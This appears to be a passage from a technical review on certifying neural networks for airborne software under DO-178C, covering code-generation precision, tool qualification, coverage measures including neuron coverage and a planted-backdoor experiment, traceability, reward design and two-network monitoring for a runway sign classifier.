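- Order of arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.
- Timing and memory. The same arithmetic can miss its deadline on a slower processor, or need more memory than the target has.

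Valot and colleagues rank descriptions of a network by how many numerical choices they specify. The loosest gives only the mathematics. The next adds number formats and what happens on overflow, and the one after that adds the order of every operation and the approximations used. The most detailed also specifies the compiler, the hardware and the rounding, so the code reproduces the trained network bit for bit. This takes a lot of work because it requires reverse-engineering a training framework that changes regularly.

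ONNX is one of the less precisely defined formats. It records number formats but does not define what happens when a result falls outside their range, and some of its operator definitions omit critical details. The SONNX working group has started on a safety-related profile of ONNX that would define the operators formally. Developers of code generators could then test their translation rules against exact definitions, and a qualified generator for networks would be easier to justify.

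### How large the differences are

Valot and colleagues do not demand bit-for-bit equality. They ask how far the code may drift from the trained network before the code breaks a requirement that the network met. Write f for the true value, f₁ for the trained network's output and f₂ for the code's. Then

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

The weight estimator's worst error on its test data was 0.55 and the designers allowed 1.0, which leaves about 0.45 for error from the translation. Valot and colleagues repeated this calculation for every quality measure the designers had set and kept the tightest limit. For the weight estimator, that limit came from R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for. The network scored 0.841 against a minimum of 0.83, which left a permitted difference of only 0.008.

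They then measured the largest difference between the trained network and its implementation over 4,288 test samples for the weight network and 2,000 for the loads network. The 32-bit C code ran on an embedded PowerPC processor, and the reduced formats ran on a desktop-class server.

| Number format | Weight network (limit 0.008) | Loads network (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, generated C | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
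| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| BF16 (a 32-bit number cut to 16 bits) | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01, fails |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

The loads network gave the same 32-bit figure with ACETONE and with onnx2c, another open-source generator. Valot and colleagues count both results of 0.01 as failures, although the printed figure is under the limit. Translation at full precision is therefore nearly harmless for these networks, but aggressive rounding is harmful, and it starts to matter at a different point for each network.

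The team obtained these figures under favourable conditions, with compiler optimisation switched off. Optimisation would have let the compiler rearrange more of the arithmetic. The figures also cover only the test samples. Valot and colleagues suggest that a test set chosen to judge the network may not be suitable for checking the implementation, and that future work might prove that the limit holds or bound the probability of exceeding it.

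For a network as small as the altitude hold, a team could test nearly every input. Two altitudes in whole feet from 0 to 50,000 and three yes-or-no signals make about 20 billion combinations. A desktop computer could run them in hours, but the flight computer would need much longer. *NeuroCodeBench* settles some of its 607 safety properties by trying every possible floating-point input.

### A faithful copy of a wrong network

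Suppose the altitude-hold team does all this and finds that the C code never differs from the trained network by more than 0.001 feet per minute. Suppose also that few training flights had the override on with a large altitude error, and that in this situation the network commands a climb of 300 feet per minute when it should command zero. The C code also commands 300, and every back-to-back test passes.

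Testing against the override requirement would catch this fault if somebody wrote a test case with a large altitude error. No requirement covers the response to the flickering ground-proximity signal, so nothing would catch a bad response to it. Code that matched the model exactly would still contain both faults when it ran on the aircraft.

Translating the helicopter networks into C code added very little to their total error. The trained weight estimator was off by 0.053 on average, about 75,000 times the largest difference that the 32-bit C code introduced. Valot and colleagues note that their check of the implementation requires no knowledge of the true values. This makes the check convenient for software engineers, but it also means the check cannot be used to judge how accurate the network is.

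### Whether training software is a tool

A training program produces the 4,609 parameters of the altitude-hold network. Criterion 1, read literally, applies because these parameters are part of the airborne software and the program could insert an error into them. At level A, that would mean TQL-1 for the training program and perhaps for much of the framework it runs on.

However, a tool needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output. Compilers also produce the code that goes on board, and applicants commonly leave them unqualified because the tests run on the compiled program. Engineers who choose a controller's gains by hand don't go through tool qualification either. It is also hard to say what qualifying a training program would show. A tester can check that a code generator follows its translation rules, but no rule states which parameters are right for a given set of flights.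 An optimiser that works exactly as specified will still produce a bad network from a bad scoring formula.

The case for tool qualification starts from the weakness of checks on the network itself. Suppose a bug in the software that records the simulated flights leaves the landing gear signal stuck at "up". The network learns to stop commanding whenever the ground is close, even with the gear down. If the team's test flights come from the same software, the network can pass the tests and the bug can go undetected. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending the qualification criteria to data management and training tools, as a way to make up for some of the known gaps in verifying networks, which are mainly in traceability and coverage.

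EASA's machine learning guidance takes a middle position and treats the trained model separately from the version that runs on the aircraft. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, applicants must identify the training environment, but must qualify it only if they claim certification credit for it. EASA prefers applicants to rely on it as little as possible. Applicants must also show that converting the trained model for use on board did not degrade its behaviour.

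This seems right for the optimiser. Tests can check the result against a requirement without trusting the training program, and a qualified optimiser would have nothing to be judged against if there were no requirement. The argument for qualifying data tools is much stronger, at least when the same tool prepares both training and test data, because their correct output is easy to define. For example, the gear signal in the record must match the gear in the simulated flight. A program that computes the test scores falls under at least criterion 3 if nobody checks its results.

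Some products can both train a network and generate its code. One is AIDGE, a French platform that Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues examine in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*. Under DO-330, an applicant who wanted to qualify only the code generator in such a platform would need a protection mechanism that keeps the unqualified functions from affecting the generated code.

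A team can also avoid relying on any one training tool. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a level C system that reads airport signs with two different networks. One person trained a network in MATLAB on images from the FlightGear simulator, and another trained a different network in Python on images from X-Plane. A monitor blocks the output when the networks disagree on the sign or when the positions they give for it in the image are too far apart. A bug in one training framework is unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in both networks. An error common to both simulators, such as signs that are always clean, could still cause both networks to fail.

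## What coverage shows, and why it fails on a network

Even if the C code closely matches the trained network, the team still has to test the network against its requirements, and the authority has to accept that the tests are sufficient. DO-178C uses coverage analysis to assess whether software has been tested enough.

### What an uncovered element means

Requirements coverage is the share of the requirements that the tests exercise. Structural coverage is the share of the program's structure that those same tests exercise. DO-178C has three measures of it, and each higher level adds to the one below:

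- Statement coverage, from level C up, means that every statement ran at least once.
- Decision coverage, from level B up, means that every decision also came out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), at level A, means that the tests also show each condition in a decision changing the outcome independently. A condition is a single yes-or-no term, such as "gear up".

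Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, explain why a team needs both requirements coverage and structural coverage. Requirements coverage generally finds required functions that the program lacks, while structural coverage generally finds functions in the program that no requirement mentions.

This works only if the tests come from the requirements. A test written just to run the stray branch above 30,000 feet would raise the coverage figure and hide the problem.

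When some code stays uncovered, the team has to explain it. There are four usual explanations:

| Explanation | Example in the altitude hold | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | No test has an altitude error above 200 feet, so the limiter never acts | Adds the test |
| Missing requirement | The code rejects altimeter readings above 60,000 feet, a sensible check that nobody wrote down | Writes the requirement, informs the safety engineers and tests it |
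| Extraneous code | The stray branch above 30,000 feet | Removes it |
| Deactivated code | An option for another aircraft type | Shows that it cannot run by accident |

A reviewer can choose between these explanations by reading the uncovered lines. Structural coverage depends on this step, and a network makes it very difficult.

### Four tests for one decision

In the altitude hold code, an if-statement sets the output to zero when the decision "(ground proximity and gear up) or pilot override" is true. A single test in which the decision is true runs every statement in this code. Decision coverage also needs a test in which the decision is false.

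MC/DC needs at least four tests for three conditions, which have eight possible combinations. In these four tests the aircraft is 100 feet too low, so the function should command 500 feet per minute unless the decision is true.

| Test | Ground proximity | Gear up | Pilot override | Decision | Expected output (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | True | 0 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | False | 500 |
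| 3 | Yes | No | No | False | 500 |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | True | 0 |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in ground proximity and give different decisions. The same is true of tests 1 and 3 for the gear, and of tests 2 and 4 for the override.

Tests must show that each condition acts independently, not just that it takes both values. Suppose the team ran only three tests: ground proximity with the gear up, ground proximity with the gear down and the override on, and no signals at all. Every condition would have been both true and false, but a faulty program that ignored the gear and stopped commanding whenever the ground was close would pass all three. Test 3 in the table catches it. Chilenski and Kurtz found this weakness in the common shortcut of counting the branches taken in the compiled program instead of checking each condition's independence. For decisions of this shape, three tests can cover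 every branch.

MC/DC does not guarantee that the tests find every fault either. Test 4 exposes the misplaced brackets in "ground proximity and (gear up or pilot override)" because the faulty decision is false and the program commands 500. The team could instead have tested the override with ground proximity on and the gear down. That test also satisfies MC/DC when paired with test 3, but the correct and faulty decisions are both true, so the tests would miss the fault.

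### Coverage of the model

Model coverage applies the same idea to a design model. It measures how much of the model is exercised by simulation cases based on the model's parent requirements. If a designer adds an unwanted block that zeroes the output above 30,000 feet, those cases won't exercise the block, and the team can find it before anyone writes code.

Under DO-331, a team that has fully covered its diagram generally still has to meet DO-178C's structural coverage objectives for the code. TASKING quotes an answer to this effect from the supplement's frequently asked questions. The objectives still apply because simulating the diagram can't run code that isn't in it. In the altitude hold, for example, it would never run the stray branch if that branch came from a programmer's old file. Code generators and compilers can also add code that has no counterpart in the model.

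The same answer allows an exception in rare situations, which the applicant has to agree with the authorities case by case. The applicant would probably have to show that everything in the code has a counterpart in the model, and a qualified code generator would help show this.

### One input runs the whole network

Suppose each of the 128 hidden units in the altitude-hold network uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common nonlinear function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each unit is then either on or off for a given input.

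The C code consists of loops that multiply and add, plus one comparison with zero that every hidden unit shares. Any input runs the loops from start to finish. If it switches at least one unit on and at least one off, the comparison is also both true and false during the run. Every decision in this code has only one condition, so MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage. A single input can therefore reach 100% on all three of DO-178C's coverage measures.

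Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested real networks in *DeepXplore* and found that, for most of them, one randomly picked input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the network's units. Model coverage has the same weakness, since one simulation exercises every multiplication in a network drawn as a diagram. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that a network can meet DO-178C's structural coverage objectives, but the result is not representative. The team then needs another way to detect unintended functions.

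The pattern of units that are on and off determines which linear formula the network applies to its inputs, so a pattern is roughly like a path through the code of an ordinary program. A network with 128 units has up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

This network can reach far fewer patterns. With the three yes-or-no signals fixed, only the two altitudes vary, so the inputs form a plane. Each first-layer unit switches along a straight line in that plane, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 regions. The second layer can cut each region into at most 2,081 pieces, which gives at most about 35 million patterns across the eight combinations of signals. The number is this small because the network has so few inputs. In a network that takes an image with 64 or more pixels, 64 first-layer units alone could produce all 2⁶⁴ patterns.

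### Counting units instead of statements

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage, and other researchers soon refined it. The measures below are all defined on single units (the "neurons"), and some compare a unit's output with its range on the training data.

| Measure | What the tests must do to cover a unit |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push its output above a chosen threshold at least once |
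| k-multisection coverage | Put its output in each of k equal sections of its training range |
| Boundary coverage | Push its output above, and also below, its training range |
| Strong activation coverage | Push its output above its training range |
| Top-k coverage | Make it one of the k most active units in its layer at least once |

Neuron coverage gives the altitude-hold network 128 targets. With k set to 1,000, k-multisection coverage gives it 128,000.

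High neuron coverage is often very easy to reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies 14 variants of neuron coverage and related measures to five networks. With the activation threshold at zero, the standard test images covered every unit in two of the networks. In a third, a tenth of the test images was enough to reach maximum coverage.

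Coverage was lower in their one aviation example, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance and heading from the runway centreline using a camera image reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. About a third of its units never switched on across 7,386 simulated test images. That might be a useful warning about the test set, but it's hard to act on. Usman and colleagues write of an uncovered unit in another network that either the network does not need it or the tests have not exercised it properly. A reviewer considers similar explanations for uncovered code, but can't read a network's unit to see which is right.

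### MC/DC for networks

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC by treating each unit as a decision and the units in the layer before it as its conditions. For example, sign-sign coverage of unit 12 in the first hidden layer and unit 40 in the second requires two inputs between which both units switch on or off while the other 63 first-layer units do not switch. The two hidden layers of the altitude-hold network have 4,096 such pairs of units.

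A unit's output can also change a lot without the unit switching, so Sun and colleagues defined three more criteria:

- Value-sign coverage: no first-layer unit switches, but the chosen one changes by a significant amount and the second-layer unit switches.
- Sign-value coverage: the chosen first-layer unit alone switches, and the second-layer unit changes significantly without switching.
- Value-value coverage: no unit in the first layer switches, and neither does the second-layer unit, but both of the chosen units change significantly.

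The developer decides how large a change counts as significant. Sun and colleagues used a factor of 2 for the change in the second-layer unit's value in sign-value coverage, and a factor of 5 in value-value coverage.

A program tested the criteria on ten networks that read handwritten digits by searching for pairs of inputs that would meet each target. It reached sign-sign coverage of 86.7% to 100%. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting pairs contained an adversarial example, which is an input almost identical to a correctly labelled one that the network labels differently. A search guided by these criteria therefore finds errors, but this search also tried to keep the two inputs as close together as possible, which is itself a good way to find adversarial examples. The result doesn't show how much the coverage targets contributed.

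Sun and colleagues also describe a stricter measure, safety coverage, which requires at least one test for every reachable on/off pattern. They consider it computationally intractable for networks with many inputs. For the altitude hold, running 35 million tests is feasible, although the team would still need to know the right output for each.

In ordinary MC/DC, test 3 shows that the gear signal matters independently, and a requirement states how it should matter. No requirement mentions unit 12 of the network, so showing that it affects unit 40 doesn't confirm or contradict anything the team intended.

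### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The early evidence for these measures was weak. Pei and colleagues found thousands of errors in 15 networks, but they searched for inputs that both raised neuron coverage and made similar networks disagree. They note that high neuron coverage alone may not trigger many errors.

Other early experiments added adversarial inputs to a test set and reported that coverage rose. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) showed that adding ordinary inputs could raise coverage just as much. A test set of 5,000 ordinary images gave an image classifier k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

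Chen and colleagues then kept the test set size fixed and varied the share of adversarial inputs. They built 500 test sets for each of 29 combinations of network and attack method, and measured the correlation between coverage and that share. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation was at least moderate (0.4 or more on a scale from −1 to 1) in only one combination and negative in 13. On one network trained on driving images it was −0.99, so coverage fell almost steadily as the share of adversarial inputs rose. Strong activation coverage did best among the measures based on single units, with at least a moderate correlation in five combinations.

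Chen and colleagues had more success with surprise coverage, which measures how far the network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to the training data, rather than tracking individual units. It divides the range of differences into sections and counts how many the tests reach. One version had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine networks. But it depends on an upper limit that filters out irrelevant inputs, and nobody has a rule for setting that limit. When the researchers lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, one correlation dropped from 0.91 to 0.08 and another from 0.71 to −0.86. An applicant could hardly justify such a sensitive measure to an authority.

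Neural Coverage, one of the most prominent newer measures, uses the spread of the units' outputs and needs no thresholds. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that a coverage measure should never fall when the team adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a maximum so that the team knows when to stop. Neural Coverage fails all three. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Its inventors fixed this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

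Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. Language models are much larger than flight controllers and do a very different job, but the result agrees with Chen's.

One defence of network coverage is that these studies measure the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues point out that coverage is not the same as the ability to reveal faults, even in ordinary software, where a single test that triggers a bug has less coverage than a broad set of tests that all pass. They also observe that most studies count only adversarial examples as faults and ignore ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong. This second objection is a good one for the altitude hold, where nobody is likely to craft adversarial altimeter readings.

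The measures do better by the broader standard of thoroughness. Ren and colleagues found that coverage tracked the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and the balance between categories in 30. Usman and colleagues built test sets of 800 handwritten digits, some with only one of the ten digits and others with up to all ten. Accuracy stayed between 95% and 98%, so it did not reveal when a set contained only sevens, for example. Eleven of the 14 coverage measures were highest for the set with all ten digits. Network coverage can therefore help a team notice that its tests are too narrow, which is one of the purposes of structural coverage.

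### Looking for an unintended function

Certification uses coverage mainly to expose unintended functions. In a network, the closest thing to the stray branch above 30,000 feet is a backdoor, and Usman and colleagues planted one. They added a small white square to the corner of 600 out of 60,000 images of handwritten digits and trained a network to classify any image with the square as a "7". The network classified 98.63% of normal test images correctly, but only 10.38% of those with the square.

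They then measured coverage for sets of 1,000 test images, replacing between 0% and 10% of the images with marked ones. Accuracy fell from 98.52% to 89.60%. Neuron coverage and all four MC/DC criteria stayed almost the same, and some fell slightly. Both versions of k-multisection coverage rose, as did boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and one version of top-k coverage.

Even the measures that rose don't reveal unintended functions the way structural coverage does for code. Usman and colleagues knew about the square and put it in the tests, but a reviewer looking for an unintended function doesn't know what triggers it. In ordinary code the reviewer doesn't need to know, because a stray branch that no test triggers shows up as uncovered. In the network, neuron coverage at threshold zero was already 100% on the images without a square, so there were no uncovered neurons left to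 investigate.

Boundary coverage has the opposite problem. The standard test sets for five networks covered only 0.58% to 5.55% of its targets. Because most targets go uncovered even in ordinary networks, an uncovered target is not evidence of a hidden function. High-resolution k-multisection coverage has a milder form of this problem, since the standard tests left 29% to 56% of its sections uncovered.

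These failures have a common cause, which is that a network does not keep its behaviors separate as code can. The stray branch in the altitude hold has its own place in the code, so everything else can run without it. The units that respond to the white square also help to read ordinary digits, so ordinary tests exercise them.

### Covering the inputs instead

A team can also measure how well its tests cover the inputs rather than the network's structure. For the altitude hold, it could divide each of the two altitudes into 50 bands of 1,000 feet. With eight combinations of signals, this makes 20,000 cells, and the team would count how many contain at least one test.

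Applying the same count to the training data would have revealed the fault in the earlier example, where few training flights combined the override with a large altitude error, because the cells for that combination would have been nearly empty. Unlike an idle unit, an empty cell stands for flight conditions that an engineer can name and then decide whether they matter. An input grid is closer to requirements coverage than to structural coverage because it shows whether the tests span the conditions the team listed.

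Covering the input space cell by cell is less effective at finding unintended functions. Suppose the network commands a sudden descent only for one combination of signals, when each altitude is within a particular 200-foot band. One random test in the cell containing that region has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the descent. Smaller cells improve the odds, and with so few inputs the team could test every combination in whole feet. The team also needs an expected result for each test, and it still lacks one for cases such as the flickering ground-proximity signal.

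Images are harder to cover because a grid over thousands of pixels isn't useful. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) train a second network to compress images into a short list of features, then count which combinations of features the tests cover. Kim and colleagues report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. However, the measure relies on the second network to find the features that matter, and that network is also opaque.

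Engineers can instead list conditions such as fog or a dirty sign and tag each image with those that apply, as the developers of the two-network runway sign classifier did. Approval of automated vehicles uses a similar idea, coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added condition, a problem that *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) addresses. Tags also record only the conditions that somebody thought of, so a white square in the corner of the image would go uncounted.

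## Tracing requirements into a trained network

Structural coverage cannot expose an unintended function in a network, so certification relies more on traceability, DO-178C's other means of finding one. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the usual trace as a comment above a function in the source code, giving the number of the requirement that the function serves. The comment proves nothing, but an engineer writing it by hand has to think of a reason for the code.

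### Links that lead everywhere

In the altitude-hold network, the override signal mixes with the other inputs from the first layer on, so almost every later parameter can affect how the network responds to it. The same parameters affect the cap on the command. If the second team tried to trace the requirements, it could link each one to all 4,609 parameters and back. This record would be complete in both directions but useless, because it would look the same for a network that had never learned the override.

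A training framework could provide finer links by listing the training examples that most influenced each weight. Aravantinos and Diehl reject this because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer who followed the link would still not know what the weight was for.

The worst loss concerns derived requirements, the design decisions that have no parent requirement. Suppose the first team, working from the block diagram, decides to ignore any ground-proximity signal shorter than half a second, so that a flicker doesn't interrupt a climb. Because this decision doesn't come from a system requirement, DO-178C requires the team to record it and pass it to the safety engineers. They can calculate that an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute loses about 8 feet in half a second, and then accept or reject the delay.

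Training also produces decisions of this kind. The network might learn to climb more gently above 35,000 feet because the simulated aircraft has little thrust to spare there. That may be sensible, but the aircraft then takes longer to leave an altitude where another aircraft may be flying, and the safety engineers would want to know. The team cannot list this decision because nobody on the team made it. Dmitriev and colleagues concede that they could not practically identify the derived requirements in their sign-reading networks.

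### Unreadable networks and unwritten requirements

A tool that translated the weights into a readable list of functions would solve only part of this problem, because the team would still have to decide whether each function was wanted. The reviewer would find "climb gently above 35,000 feet" on the list but no requirement for it. The team could then treat it as a derived requirement and send it to the safety engineers, along with perhaps hundreds of others.

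Complete requirements would make up for a network's opacity, but Aravantinos and Diehl argue that requirements are normally incomplete wherever people use networks. If engineers could refine a requirement into low-level requirements, they could program each part by hand. They turn to a network when that has failed, as it did for decades in computer vision. The argument applies well to image recognition, and to any controller whose designers can recognise good flying but cannot write down what it is. It does not apply to a network trained to copy an existing algorithm, because the algorithm is itself a complete reference.

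Gariel and colleagues expect developers to add requirements for new situations as they meet them, which closes some gaps. DO-178C allows this because it prescribes no order for writing requirements and code, as long as the two agree at the end. But developers can add requirements only for situations they encounter.

### Examples as requirements

If nobody can write the requirements, the training data might stand in for them. A programmer writes source code from low-level requirements, while a training framework produces a network from the training data, the network's architecture and the training settings. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose that these three together replace the low-level requirements and the software architecture. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel study a network that reads airport signs. They instead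 count the training data among the high-level requirements, because it shows what the network should do.

A hundred thousand examples of correct altitude holding would cover at most 0.0005% of the 20 billion possible inputs, while the single requirement "output zero while the override is on" covers 10 billion of them. Examples also leave open which of their features matter. If every override in the data happened below 10,000 feet, the data would fit "zero while the override is on" and "zero while the override is on below 10,000 feet" equally well.

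Training examples can also be wrong. Reviewers in the airport sign study checked the training set for accuracy and consistency, as they would check written requirements, but the network still did worse than expected on test images. The most common causes were too few training images for some condition and mistakes in the simulator set-up that made the ground-truth positions of signs slightly wrong. The review was meant to catch such faults, but the team found them by investigating the network's failures.

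If a written requirement is to recognise obstacles in urban streets, every image in the set will show an urban street, so linking them all to that requirement does not justify including any particular one. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest an intermediate document, the domain coverage model, which splits "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, so that each image links to a part. A part is too broad to be useful if too many images link to it, and too narrow if too few do. Aravantinos and Diehl expect engineers to settle the level of detail after seeing some of the data.

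After a safety conference rejected the proposal, they published the reviews with the paper. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its high-level requirements. This is a good objection. An ordinary trace doesn't prove compliance either, but a reviewer can follow it to a few lines of code and read them. A trace from a requirement to a set of images doesn't lead the reviewer to the part of the network that implements the requirement.

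Aravantinos and Diehl propose recording the engineers' decisions about the architecture and training settings. Each new version of the network links to the version before it and to a score showing that the new one is better. They admit that a developer could cheat by delivering only the last version and calling it a lucky first attempt. Even an honest record will show an improvement if version 12 of the altitude hold halves the average altitude error but stops obeying the override in one rare case.

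### Rewards as requirements

The altitude-hold team has no examples of correct commands, only scores for simulated flights. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning, which Aravantinos and Diehl exclude from their scope. It suits traceability even less than training on examples does, because each score, or reward, applies to a whole stretch of flight and not to a single command.

A reward also turns a prohibition into a penalty, which gains elsewhere in the score can outweigh. Suppose the score drops by 1 point per second for every 100 feet of altitude error, and by 5 points for each second in which the network commands a climb against the pilot's override. One second of forbidden climbing at 1,000 feet per minute brings the aircraft about 17 feet closer to the selected altitude. That saves about 0.17 points in every later second until the aircraft arrives, so the forbidden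 second raises the total score if more than 30 seconds of climbing remain. The aircraft climbs 500 feet in 30 seconds, so the best-scoring network commands a climb despite the override whenever the aircraft is more than about 500 feet too low.

The team can fix this fault by setting the penalty above 500 points per second, which would outweigh any gain from the forbidden climb at altitudes up to 50,000 feet. But the team has to know about the prohibition to choose that penalty, and could then have written the prohibition as a requirement. For behaviour that nobody thought about, such as the response to the flickering signal, the reward still sets a trade-off that nobody chose.

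### Treating a network as a level D design model

Dmitriev and colleagues take the most direct approach to meeting the existing rules, for software whose malfunction would have only a minor effect. They assume that the network does not learn in service and that any conventional software around it meets DO-178C in the normal way. In this approach, engineers train the network during system development, before software development starts, and give the trained network to the software team as a DO-331 design model.

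This matches the DO-331 arrangement in which one model, built from system-level requirements, serves as both the high-level and low-level software requirements. The guidance for high-level requirements applies to the written requirements from which the model is built. The network counts as low-level requirements, which is plausible because a programmer can code its multiplications and additions without further information.

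No objective on low-level requirements applies at level D, so developers do not have to trace the weights, list derived requirements inside them or show that tests cover them. They still have to write good requirements for the network, test the compiled program against those requirements in normal and abnormal conditions, and show that the tests cover all of them.

The team also considered classifying the weights file as a parameter data item, the DO-178C category for tables and configuration files that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. They rejected this because the applicant would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which is practical for a small table but, in their view, impossible for a large network.

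The airport sign study applied the scheme. Its system reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, so a mistake matters little. The developers generated images in the FlightGear simulator at four airports, kept 500, and split them at random into 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They added about 50 frames from online videos of real aircraft taxiing. The network had to find at least 95% of signs, an arbitrary threshold, and it found more than 99% in the combined test images.

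Eleven development and verification objectives apply at level D. The study met eight and left the other three as ordinary engineering: software architecture, producing and loading the program, and compatibility with the target computer. One of the eight concerns derived high-level requirements. The study was not part of a real aircraft project, so the team simply marked all its requirements as derived.

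The argument holds because DO-178C would accept an equally unreadable conventional program at level D, where it requires only evidence that the program does what the requirements state. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, also confine their proposal to low-criticality functions. The case study is weaker than the argument because the team repeatedly retrained the network after looking at failures on the simulated test images, so those images helped shape the network they were meant to test. Aravantinos and Diehl would use a test set only once, after the last change.

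### Two networks at level C

A second version of the sign reader warns the crew or brakes when the aircraft approaches a sign it must not pass. Its developers put this version at level C, where the low-level objectives apply. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes a way to avoid these objectives. Two dissimilar networks do the same job, and a monitor compares their outputs. Each network then needs only level D, while the system as a whole keeps level C.

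Dmitriev and colleagues built the system, except for the camera and the target hardware. They kept the level D network, YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass through 19 layers. The second network, Faster R-CNN, uses 50 layers and works in two steps, first proposing places where a sign might be and then examining them. The requirements include separate developers, training software and image simulators, as well as different electronic hardware.

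When the networks agree, the monitor outputs YOLOv2's answer. It compares the boxes they draw around a sign by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. The threshold is 0.32, so two boxes of the same size can be offset by almost half their width and still pass. Some slack is sensible because two nearly correct boxes can err in opposite directions.

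The developers used FlightGear test images to choose a threshold of 0.32, which was meant to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Only about 2% of pairs fall below it on the curve they fitted to those images. They did not measure how often a wrong answer gets past the monitor, which is a separate question from availability.

They also tied the images to written data requirements with tags for airport, weather, time of day, distance, camera height and sideways offset. A tool collected the tags into a table of links in both directions and counted the images for each requirement. This is close to a domain coverage model, and it is probably the most reusable part of the study. It still leaves gaps that a count per tag does not reveal:

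- The listed conditions make 1,296 combinations, and the table of links covers 552 images, so at least 744 combinations have no image.
- The data requirements ask for images taken 10 to 16 metres from the sign. The system requirement, carried over from level D, is to recognise signs up to 75 metres away.

The team then went through 23 objectives that level C adds, leaving out those for planning and for source code.

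| How the study accounts for the objective | Number | What these objectives cover |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Developing low-level requirements (the networks themselves), checking them against the high-level ones by testing, and reviewing test cases, procedures and results |
| Met on the network instead of the compiled program | 4 | Compliance and robustness of the program against low-level requirements; review of its test procedures and results |
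| Justified by the two-network architecture | 5 | Listing derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, test coverage of low-level requirements, statement coverage, and coverage of the coupling between components |

The last row is slightly overstated, because the team says that traditional analysis would work for the coupling between components and that the study didn't include it. The remaining four objectives depend on the architecture, and they are the ones that expose unintended functions. Two of the 14 direct successes are also weakly supported. Colleagues reviewed the networks for conformity to design standards, which they can do for the number and type of layers but hardly for the weights.

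### Whether the two networks fail together

Two networks can make up for missing traces only if they rarely share an unintended function. The monitor will catch the error if only one network reads a dirty "3" as an "8", but if both do, it will accept the "8" as confirmed.

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some proposed having several teams write the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it. They ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with a trusted version. Six versions never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs,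 including two on which eight versions failed. Their figures imply about 126 shared failures if the versions had failed independently.

The shared faults Knight and Leveson examined involved both universities, so different backgrounds did not prevent them. They also did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested. Several students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which causes errors when a computer rounds. Others forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Some parts of the problem were hard, and the students made mistakes in the same parts. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small program and did not claim that voting is worthless.

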